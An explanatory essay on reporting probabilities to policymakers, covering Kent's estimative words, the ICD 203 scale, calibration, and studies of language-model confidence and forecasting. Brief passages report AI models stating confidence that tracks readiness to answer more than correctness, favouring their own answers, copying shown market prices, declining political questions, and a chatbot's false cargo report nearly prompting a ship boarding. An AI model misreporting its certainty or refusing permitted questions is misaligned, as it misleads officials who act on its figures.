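# Words or numbers: how AI systems should report probabilities to policymakers

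## Credences and the briefs that carry them

Governments act on things they cannot know for certain, such as whether a ceasefire will hold or what a foreign ship is carrying. The people who brief them have to say how likely each possibility is, and since the 1950s they have argued about whether to do it in words or in numbers. AI systems now draft parts of intelligence reports, and officials have begun to ask chatbots for policy advice, so the argument now extends to AI systems.

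Here is one sentence from an imaginary brief to a foreign minister, written three ways:

- The ceasefire is likely to hold until the end of June.
- There is a 70% chance that the ceasefire will hold until the end of June.
- There is a 60 to 80% chance that the ceasefire will hold until the end of June.

"Likely" is a probability word, meaning a word or phrase that states a probability without a figure. The minister learns little from it except that the writer thinks the ceasefire is more likely to hold than not. One of her officials may read it as 60% and another as 85%. The 70% is a point number, meaning a single figure. She can compare it with last week's 80% and later check it against what happened, but she can't tell from it whether the writer had three good sources or a hunch. The range, with its lower and upper figures, seems to add some information about the writer's evidence, but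 she has to guess what the two figures mean. The writer may accept any figure between them, or two analysts may have disagreed and the brief covers both views.

Some briefs use a combined format, which puts a probability word and a figure or range in the same sentence, as in "likely (about 70%)". Some agencies also publish a standard scale that assigns each probability word a numeric range.

Whether in words or numbers, the writer is trying to pass on a credence, which is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1 (or 0% to 100%), that something is or will be true. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a credence was good. If a writer gives a ceasefire a 70% chance of lasting through May and it collapses that month, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Judging credences takes many forecasts, and the usual test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. When a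 well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them turn out to be true.

But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Suppose 50 of 100 ceasefires hold. One forecaster gives each a 50% chance of holding. Another gives 90% to fifty of them, of which 45 hold, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 5 hold. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is far more useful because she distinguishes the ceasefires likely to hold from those likely to fail. The Brier score captures this difference by averaging the squared gaps between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and here the first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second 0.09. A forecast of "likely" can't be scored this way until someone assigns the word a number.

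The format can also change what the minister does. Suppose moving a relief depot out of the border zone costs £3.5 million, and losing it in renewed fighting would cost £10 million. Moving it is worthwhile if the chance of a collapse is above 35%. That is her decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting, given the costs. If the brief gives the point number, 30%, she leaves the depot where it is. The range, 20 to 40%, leaves her undecided because it includes the threshold, and the word alone gives her no number to compare with it.

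The point number is not necessarily the best of the three. If the writer could not tell 30% from 40%, the depot stays where it is because of false precision, which means giving a figure that is finer than the forecaster's knowledge supports or that makes the evidence look better than it is. A figure also tends to pull the reader's own later estimate toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A minister who has read "70%" may find it hard to arrive at 40% by herself.

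### Credence, evidence strength and answer confidence

Briefs often confuse the credence in an event with evidence strength, which is the quality and quantity of the evidence behind that credence. Someone about to toss a fair coin has excellent evidence for their 50% credence in heads. Someone guessing at an election in a country they have never read about may also write 50%, but they have no evidence and should expect to change that figure after an hour's reading.

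US intelligence agencies call evidence strength "analytic confidence" and keep it apart from likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence directive better known as ICD 203, uses likelihood for an event or development and confidence for the basis of the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because a hurried reader of "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could remember only "high" or only "unlikely".

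Answer confidence is an AI system's stated probability that its own answer is correct. For example, a system asked which country builds a certain missile may name one and add "90%". Most studies of AI calibration measure answer confidence because exam and quiz questions come with an answer key, so a researcher can mark thousands of them without waiting for anything to happen. Policymakers, however, usually need a credence about the world, often about future events.

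For yes-or-no questions, an attentive reader can easily convert a system's confidence in its answer into a credence about the event. A system that answers "No, the ceasefire will not hold" with 80% confidence has a credence of 20% that it will hold. Longer answers are harder to interpret. Suppose a system writes two pages that put the chance of a collapse at 30%, and adds that it is 90% confident in this assessment. The 90% might describe the quality of the evidence or mean that a second run would produce the same two pages, but it is not the chance of anything that could happen by the end of June. A good record on quiz questions also doesn't show that a system will do well on ceasefires, because somebody has already written down the answer to a quiz question.

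### Kent and the "serious possibility"

Sherman Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* is the standard account of how the dispute over words began. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments. In March 1951 the agencies issued an assessment of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Its key judgment was that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility".

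A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds he and his colleagues had in mind. Kent told him about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board. They had all agreed to the wording, but each had somewhat different odds in mind. The lowest were 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. Kent found this perhaps more troubling than the misunderstanding with the State Department. About twenty experts had worked over the text, and it was the twenty-ninth estimate in the series. He wondered how often they had agreed on the wording of earlier estimates without agreeing on what it meant.

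With Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board, he set about building a scale. They began with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, and soon gave that up. The distinctions were sharper than intelligence data could justify, and the reader would have missed the precision anyway. So one of the earliest complaints about false precision in this field came from the man who was arguing for numbers. On the second try they began with the odds and kept five grades:

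- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

They reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. They also ruled out adding an adjective, as in "serious possibility."

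Kent wanted analysts to agree on the odds among themselves and then express them with a word from one of the five grades, not a percentage. Even that met resistance from colleagues he called "poets"; he called his own side "mathematicians". One poet compared him to sociologists who use artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. The poets also wanted to keep phrases like "may well" for cases where the evidence was too weak for "probably". Kent thought such phrases let writers hint at odds without committing to any, and he seems right. But he conceded that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that they would miss the distinctions in careful wording. Part of his difficulty was what researchers now call numeracy, skill in understanding and using numbers, including percentages and probabilities. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled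 for nagging his associates.

Two of Kent's footnotes deal with problems that a scale does not remove. If an important event has a 30% chance of being real, an analyst following his chart should call it "improbable", but Kent saw that this would sound much more negative than the analyst meant. Probability words can draw attention to the event happening ("a small chance") or not happening ("unlikely"), a property now called directionality. The other footnote is about the phrase "we believe it likely that". If "we believe" means 75% and "likely" means 75%, a literal reader could multiply them and get 56%. Kent ruled that only "likely" should count. An AI system that reports 75% confidence that something is likely creates the same ambiguity.

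Kent's essay appeared with a companion survey, David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. Wark had 240 intelligence analysts put percentages on 41 expressions, and 63 policy officers did the same for a shorter list. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of people came within 10 points of the most common answer. "Probably" met this standard easily, with 90% of the analysts within 10 points of 75%. "Serious possibility" did not, with 49% of analysts near the most common answer and two separate peaks in the responses. Policy officers generally read the expressions a little lower than analysts did. The survey supports Kent's case for ordinary words like "probable" and his dislike of "serious possibility". It is weaker evidence on whether the poets were a minority. Only one of the 303 respondents thought that no expression on the list could be given a number, but Wark suspected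 that many who disliked the exercise had not returned the form.

US intelligence now has the kind of scale that Kent gave up on. Analysts who express a likelihood must take their terms from one of two sets in ICD 203:

| Band | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5 to 20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20 to 45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45 to 55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
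| 55 to 80% | likely | probable |
| 80 to 95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95 to 99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The bands range in width from 4 points at the ends to 25 for "likely" and "unlikely", and they touch, so exactly 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". They also don't match Kent's. He would have called 85% "probable", but under ICD 203 it is "highly probable". For the minister in the example, "likely" on this scale means that the chance of a collapse is between 20% and 45%, which still doesn't settle what to do with the depot.

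### AI systems in government briefing

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced in an April 2026 speech that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that he expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said the tools will not do the analysts' thinking but will help draft key judgments and compare drafts against tradecraft standards. Those standards, set out in ICD 203, include rules on likelihood terms. Key judgments contain such terms, as with "serious possibility" in 1951, and choosing between "likely" and "very likely" is a fair part of the analysts' thinking.

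*AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* by a counterintelligence analyst writing as William Martin, describes intelligence as fundamentally a form of delegation. Decision makers cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or look at its missiles themselves, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them. An analyst who passes that work on to an AI system delegates it a second time. Kent could answer when the State Department asked what odds he had in mind, but an analyst who has accepted a "likely" from an AI draft may have had no odds in mind.

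In the same journal, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) warns that analysts may also give too much weight to AI-generated assessments, which sound authoritative. The Atlantic Council's *AI agents promise a life free from friction* (2026) similarly warns that users in general can get a false sense of certainty from fluent answers that leave out the uncertainty.

British ministers may end up consulting AI without an analyst in between. James Ancell, head of foresight at a Cabinet Office data and analysis centre, sketched three possible futures in the Government Analysis Function's *How AI will reshape government analysis*. In one, AI generates the insights and analysts verify everything before it reaches a decision maker. In another, called "Self-Service", ministers query AI systems directly and analysts mostly build and maintain the systems. In the third, AI forecasts the outcomes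 of policies and analysts help ministers interpret the forecasts. Ancell, writing after news stories about a UK minister who used AI for policy advice, expects a blend of the three. The format of a probability matters most in the self-service case, because no analyst is there to ask what "likely" means or notice that a percentage refers to the wrong thing. Ancell also points out that ministers won't have more time to read papers just because the papers are produced faster.

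Things can go wrong even with an analyst in the chain. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, describes an incident from that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked harder at the report and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

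According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The system combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and came to the wrong conclusion. The analyst went back to AI to have this conclusion written up in the usual format for intelligence reports, and then circulated it. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, noted that the familiar format apparently made the result look like any conventional intelligence product.

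The accounts by Ynet and Schuler mention no probability word, figure or confidence level in the report, so it is unclear how much certainty the report expressed. The formatting step may have removed a hedge from the chatbot's first answer, or there may never have been one.

The cargo was a present fact, not a forecast, so the useful number would have been answer confidence, the probability that the chatbot had identified the material correctly. The decision threshold for boarding a Chinese ship is very high, and an honest 60% would probably have led officials to recheck the manifest before any aircraft took off. A mistaken 95% could have led them to act sooner. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake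 Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

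## How an AI system arrives at the credence it reports

If the analyst who asked a chatbot about the Chinese ship's cargo had also asked for a probability, the chatbot would almost certainly have given one. Chatbots will attach a percentage to nearly anything. How reliable that percentage is depends on how the system produced it, which the reader of a finished brief usually cannot tell.

### Where the number comes from

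A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and anyone with access to these probabilities can use them as a measure of confidence. Suppose someone asks a model whether a ceasefire will hold until the end of June, and it puts 0.62 on "Yes", 0.18 on "No" and the rest on other openings. Counting only the two answers, "Yes" gets 0.62 out of 0.80, or about 78%. For longer answers, the probabilities of the tokens have to be combined. Multiplying them penalises length, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead. For example, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 multiply to 0.36 but have a geometric mean of 0.71. Both figures describe how likely the model was to write those words, and a model that has a fact right may still split its probability between two ways of phrasing it.

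In repeated sampling, the user puts the same question to the model, say, 20 times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answers agree. If 14 of the 20 runs end in "Yes", the figure is 70%. This percentage measures consistency, so a model that picked up a false claim in training may repeat it in all 20 runs.

Most people ask the model how confident it is, and it writes "85%" or "very likely" after its answer. The model generates this stated confidence token by token, like the rest of its text. Nothing in the procedure makes it match the token probabilities or the results of repeated sampling.

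Dedicated forecasting systems do much more work per question. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual design as a leading commercial model inside a "scaffold", a program that uses prompts and tools to guide the model through a long research process. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, one such system, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves and filters recent material, and has several models make forecasts. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final figure.

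The platform Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasting bots. Its *FutureEval* page reports that most winners average several forecasts, adjust the result based on past performance, and keep it between a minimum and a maximum. In the simplest case, if events that a bot put at 90% have happened 75% of the time, the bot reports 75% the next time it arrives at 90%.

A government that buys a closed model can use it only through the vendor's interface. It can always ask the model to state its confidence or repeat the question. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) did both with Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, and also had each model judge its own finished answer in a separate call. It measured agreement using three extra runs, so the score could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A finer score would need more runs, which would cost more. The buyer may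 also be unable to control the randomness, as the Sonnet interface did not accept a setting for it.

Token probabilities are available only if the vendor's interface returns them, and many interfaces don't. The buyer can add the scaffold, the averaging and the correction to a closed model without the vendor's help, but the correction requires someone to keep a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

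### Scoring five forecasts

Most researchers compare these systems by their Brier scores. Here are five invented forecasts for June from one system:

| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ceasefire holds | 70% | yes (1) | 0.09 |
| Parliament passes the budget | 90% | yes (1) | 0.01 |
| The central bank cuts rates | 60% | no (0) | 0.36 |
| The border crossing reopens | 20% | no (0) | 0.04 |
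| The defence minister resigns | 10% | yes (1) | 0.81 |

The squared gaps average 0.262, which is the system's Brier score. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time, even though it was on the right side of 50% in three cases out of five. Most of the error came from the resignation forecast. If the system had given the resignation a 30% chance, its score would have been 0.198.

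The score also rewards honesty. A forecaster whose real credence is *q* but who reports *p* should expect a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Only the second term depends on what she reports, and it is zero when she reports what she believes. Rounding to the nearest 5% worsens her expected score by at most about 0.0006 per forecast, while reporting 95% for something she believes to be 75% likely worsens it by 0.04.

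A low Brier score can still be misleading. Suppose a system forecasts, for each of 100 countries, whether there will be a coup this year, and coups happen in about 2 of them. If it writes 2% for every country, it is calibrated and scores about 0.02, far better than the 0.25 it would get by writing 50% for every country. But its forecasts don't help a foreign ministry decide which countries to watch. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the same point about AI forecasts of prediction-market questions, noting that a low score does not by itself establish how much information the model extracted from a question. A Brier score needs a comparison, such as the score from always giving the base rate, or the score of a market or a human forecaster on the same questions.

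### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

Policymakers are most likely to see stated confidence, because it takes no extra work. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested what stated confidence measures. Its design comes from experiments in which rats choose between two options and then decide whether to wait for a reward or give up.

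In the first stage, a model answers a question and, in a separate step, reports its confidence. The prompt does not mention a second stage. In the second stage, the model sees its answer again and either commits to it, so that a fictitious user receives it, or abstains, so that the user receives "I don't know". Each trial yields a confidence report, a right or wrong answer, and a decision to commit or abstain. If stated confidence is an estimate of correctness, it should not predict the decision much better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

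Kumaran collected confidence in two verbal formats, a scale of ten labels and a number from 0 to 100, and compared these with the token probability of the chosen option, rescaled on a separate set of questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a related study, includes a ten-label scale that runs from "no chance" for 0 to 10% up to "almost certain" for 90 to 100%. Its "likely" covers 60 to 70%, compared with 55 to 80% in ICD 203.

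The yardstick was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The same measure can show how well confidence separates the answers a model later commits to from those it withholds. These are the results for four models that answered without a reasoning step (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) on two sets of multiple-choice questions:

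| Confidence signal | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for the decision minus AUROC for correctness | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Number, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, and it did so about equally weakly in words and in numbers. Both formats predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness. Over all 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format, the average difference was 0.16, and the format had no significant effect on it. The number did have one failure of its own. On one question set, more than 98% of Gemma 4's numeric answers were exactly 100, which is no help in telling good answers from bad ones. (The median for numbers leaves that case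 out.)

Kumaran tested whether the gap could arise because stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness and the model abstains whenever it falls below some cutoff. Confidence would then predict the decision well because the decision would be based on it. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. If the remainder were noise, it should predict nothing. For the ten labels, it still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. The test assumes that token probability captures most of the model's evidence about its answer, which seems reasonable for these four models.

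Kumaran used the ten labels to test four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering (Gemini Flash 3, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning on). The same gap appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.16. But token probability lost its advantage, and stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of the seven cases where both were available. Kumaran suggests that the uncertainty is spread along the chain of thought, so the probabilities at the final answer miss most of it. Lack of access to token probabilities may therefore matter less to a government that buys a reasoning model.

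Measurements inside Gemma 4 fit the behaviour. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity just after it had answered, before it saw the prompt about committing or abstaining. The classifiers predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the model's internal activity along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often it abstained.

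So when one of these models writes "90%", the figure is closer to "this answer is ready to send" than to "nine out of ten answers like this are right". Stated confidence still predicted correctness better than chance, and every model abstained more often when it was wrong. Kumaran suggests, but did not test, that training may reward models for sounding suitably cautious or sure regardless of whether they are right. GPT-4o is now an old model, and all the questions had known answers, so it is unclear how large the gap is for a current model forecasting a ceasefire.

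### Whether words or numbers are more faithful

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, instead tested whether a model's wording matches its own consistency, regardless of whether its answers are true. They sampled several answers to a question and measured consistency as the share of samples that didn't contradict the answer being scored. Another model then rated how certain that answer sounded, using a table that gives "possible" 40 to 55%, "likely" 55 to 70% and so on. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between the consistency and the rated certainty. If half the samples contradict an answer, the score is 0.5 when the model states the answer without hedging and close to 1 when it writes "possibly". A model whose wording is unrelated to its consistency scores 0.5 when averaged across all levels of consistency.

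Three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters scored 0.52 or 0.53, so their wording gave almost no information about how consistent their answers were. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores only to between 0.55 and 0.59. Eikema and colleagues then trained each model on its own answers, with hedges added to match the measured consistency. Scores rose to between 0.71 and 0.79 when the hedge was part of the sentence, and to between 0.59 and 0.73 when it was a separate sentence at the end. The largest model's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

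The researchers report that the improvement also holds when the model expresses its uncertainty as a number. This suggests that the main obstacle is training, and that a suitably trained model can convey its uncertainty in either format. A buyer is therefore unlikely to fix the problem with a better prompt. A government that runs open models could do the training itself, since it took about two and a half hours on one high-end chip, after 15 hours of preparing data.

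Faithful answers can still be odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, one trained model said it was "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley did. That may fairly describe the model's scattered guesses, but a minister would rather read that the system doesn't know.

### Different questions, different numbers

If a model had one credence and reported it in different formats, the reports should roughly agree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by asking for confidence in three ways: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a bet. In the bet, the model gained 1 point for a right answer, lost 2 for a wrong one, and could pass for 0. The numbers had a correlation of only 0.13 with the labels and −0.07 with the bets. About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, yet the model passed on the bet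 in more than a quarter of those cases. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a system that acted on a credence of 90% would never pass. At least one of the three reports must be wrong about what the model "believes", and there may be no single number behind them.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that stated confidence was also less stable when the request changed in smaller ways than when it stayed the same. The changes were to the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 100%, 0 to 10) and the key word ("probability", "certainty", "confidence").

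Token probabilities are a possible alternative to stated confidence. In preliminary tests on multiple-choice questions, *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) found them consistently better calibrated, but other studies have found the reverse.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, offer a reason for the disagreement. Using five open models and four sets of questions, they held each answer fixed and measured its token probability while changing only the text before it. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally asked for an answer and a probability. The token probabilities went from mostly underconfident to overconfident in all 20 combinations of model and question set. In 8 of the 20, the change in text also changed which signal appeared better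 calibrated.

Kim and Kang's results on stated confidence should worry anyone who pastes a claim into a chatbot and asks how likely it is to be true. They supplied answers and had the models rate them. Replacing a correct but nonstandard form of an answer with the standard form raised stated confidence by 11 points. The models rated correct answers only 6 points higher on average than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs they rated the correct answer lower. They also rated their own wrong answers 4 points higher than another model's wrong answers. Kim and Kang cite *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), which found that a chat model is more confident in an answer presented as its own than in the same answer presented as the user's. An analyst who asks a chatbot to check its own draft is therefore getting an assessment biased in the draft's favor. Kim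 and Kang tested only small models, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and no closed ones.

Stated numbers also bunch together. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) recounts earlier work by Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidence fell mostly between 80 and 100% and mostly on multiples of 5. The round numbers do little harm, as the Brier arithmetic shows, and may even protect readers from false precision. The bunching near the top does more harm, because readers can't rank claims if a model gives 95% for strong and weak ones alike. An answer of 100% also exceeds the maximum on the ICD 203 scale, which is 99%.

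Jhang's own experiments are more encouraging. In 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model gave the probability of a statement before and after reading one more sentence of evidence. In all 15, the probabilities moved the right way on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13, they moved less when the new sentence began "Someone said that" than when the prompt presented it as something learned, which is roughly how a model should treat hearsay. Jhang also asked for five candidate estimates with weights and averaged them. This reduced the share of answers at the extremes of the scale in every set-up, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. In most set-ups, the averaged estimates also responded less to the new evidence, by up to 14 points. A buyer of a closed model can use this method but should first check how it affects the forecasts.

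### How good AI forecasts of world events are now

So far, this section has covered models' confidence in answers that can already be checked and how their numbers move. Forecasts of world events have a separate literature, and its results have changed quickly. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model in its sample a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. By July 2026, the institute could find no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and several AI systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind.

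The newest comparison is from Metaculus, whose tournaments compare bots with ten professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is not statistically distinguishable from a tie (p = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval for the bots' spring score of 4.87 points behind to 2.37 ahead.

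These results are for the best bots working as a team. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals. A ministry that asks an ordinary chatbot for a forecast shouldn't expect the accuracy of a tournament winner.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the parity claim. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline dates from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, and that the questions are not the kind decision makers ask. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and had planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The Metaculus result weakens the objection about the baseline, because its professionals answered the same questions as the bots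 in the same season. The objection about the questions, such as whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, still stands.

Good Judgment also suspects copying. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current market price for some questions, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed the scores of 527 entrants in August and found none that beat the market price after correcting for the number of tests. But those entrants include the superforecasters' median forecast, so the result reflects how hard markets are to beat as much as it reflects AI's forecasting ability.

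*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions set as of 1 July 2026. It let the models search only material published before that date and blocked prediction-market sites, which made it harder to copy a market's forecast. On the 54 questions with a matching contract on the market Polymarket, six models scored close to the market price, and the best three scored slightly above it. Without search, every model scored below the market. Although the sample is small, this is decent evidence that current models can match a market by reading the same news as its traders.

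GPT-6 Astra had the highest score with full search, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.17. This is only 31% lower than the score from answering 50% to every question. On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than that constant 50%, with or without search. Search helped little or even hurt on geopolitics, perhaps because the coverage is largely commentary and rival predictions. In some cases, models gave more weight to a specific rumour than to a newer official statement. The GPT-6 models also declined to answer some political questions, which is a drawback in a system that briefs politicians.

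Wang and colleagues also measured calibration and found that it did not track accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, but its forecasts differed from the observed frequencies by 11 percentage points on average, against 6 for Astra. A buyer who looked only at the accuracy ranking would miss this difference, which matters to a reader who acts when a probability crosses a threshold. Two other models, built to return calibrated probabilities but without search, scored about the same as always forecasting 50%.

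Many governments already have a forecast from a market or their own analysts, and need to know if an AI system can improve it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, show that it can, even when it is the worse forecaster. They start from the existing forecast and move it part of the way towards the model's. If the market gives 70% and the model 55%, and past results support moving a fifth of the way, the combined forecast is 67%. Across 4,974 questions, their best single model had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts, yet combining those forecasts with the models' improved on them by 3.35%. The benefit was about half as large when the models saw the existing forecast first. The study used older open models without search, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other systems, but governments can easily get the model's forecast before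 showing it the existing one.

### What the figure can support

On most questions with a clear deadline and plenty of news coverage, a forecast from one of the best AI systems now deserves about as much trust as a professional forecaster's. There is no evidence that a percentage a chatbot adds to its answer on request deserves the same trust. Such a percentage can help an analyst decide which claims to check first, because higher figures accompany right answers somewhat more often than chance. But it isn't reliable enough to compare with a decision threshold, and replacing it with "likely" doesn't help, because the word carries the same error. Whether a model can separately report the strength of its evidence is another question.

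To act on the figure, a minister needs a long record of past forecasts on similar questions from the same model, using the same prompt and search tools. For example, the relief depot is worth moving if the chance of a collapse is above 35%, and the system gives 30%. Suppose the ministry has 100 earlier forecasts of 30%, and 30 of those events happened. The long-run frequency could still plausibly be between 21 and 39%, so the record does not settle whether the chance of a collapse is above the threshold. Narrowing that range to between 25 and 35% would take more than 300 forecasts of 30% with known outcomes, and by then the vendor will probably have replaced the model.

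## What people and AI systems take probability words to mean

When an AI system reports a probability as "likely", every analyst or AI system that handles the draft has to turn the word back into a degree of belief, and so does the minister who finally reads it. They won't all arrive at the same figure, even if the forecast has a long track record behind it.

### How much readers differ

Most probability words have fairly steady meanings when averaged over a group of people. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies, mostly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies. Those for "probable", for instance, ranged from 62 to 80%. Other work the paper reviewed suggested that meanings hold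 steady over 20 years and change only mildly in translation.

They also found a rough rule for modifiers. Adding "very" to a word halves its distance from the end of the scale, and negating the word puts it at half that distance from the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points below certainty, "very likely" should mean 85%, "unlikely" 15% and "very unlikely" 7.5%. The rule implies that "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%, although the chances of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. The data fit this well. In the averages from the 1990 synthesis, which Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) use as a human benchmark in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, and "very likely" and "very unlikely" to 93%.

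Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, also found, using other methods, that people place positive words closer to 50% than their negative counterparts, except for phrases built on "chance". Official scales do not reflect this asymmetry. In ICD 203, the bands for "likely" and "unlikely" are symmetric around 50%, so a reader who follows ordinary usage will take "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the analyst meant.

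The average probability that people assigned to "possible" ranged from 27 to 55% across the studies that Mosteller and Youtz collected. Some people put the word near zero and others near 50%, so the benchmark figure of 37% describes few people in either group. The first group seems to take "possible" to mean "we can't rule it out", and the second "it may well happen". Kent gave the word a third meaning, reserving it for events whose odds nobody could estimate.

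A minister is one reader, though, and individuals differ far more than averages do. In *How likely is "likely"?*, Collins reports a survey of 1,700 people in which the middle 90% of answers for "likely" ran from 55 to 90%. For "real possibility" they ran from 20 to 80%, about as wide as the spread for "serious possibility" in 1951. The spread for "likely" is wide enough to change the decision about the relief depot. A minister who takes "likely to hold" to mean 55% sees a 45% chance of a collapse and moves the depot, while one who takes it to mean 90% sees a 10% chance and leaves it.

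People who know an official scale don't always use it. *Perception of Probability Words* describes a survey of NATO officers who were familiar with Kent's scale. Barclay, who presented the results, concluded that the officers clearly weren't following it.

### The event behind the word

Readers also adjust a word to what they already believe about the event. "Likely" snow in Oslo sounds more probable in January than in October, because the base rate (how often such events happen) is higher in January. Suppose a reader takes "likely" by itself to mean 70% but gives a quarter of the weight to her own prior expectation. She ends up at 55% if she had expected a 10% chance, and at 75% if she had expected 90%. Some adjustment is sensible when the reader knows something the writer doesn't. But the writer has usually allowed for the base rate already, so a reader who adjusts for it again counts it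 twice.

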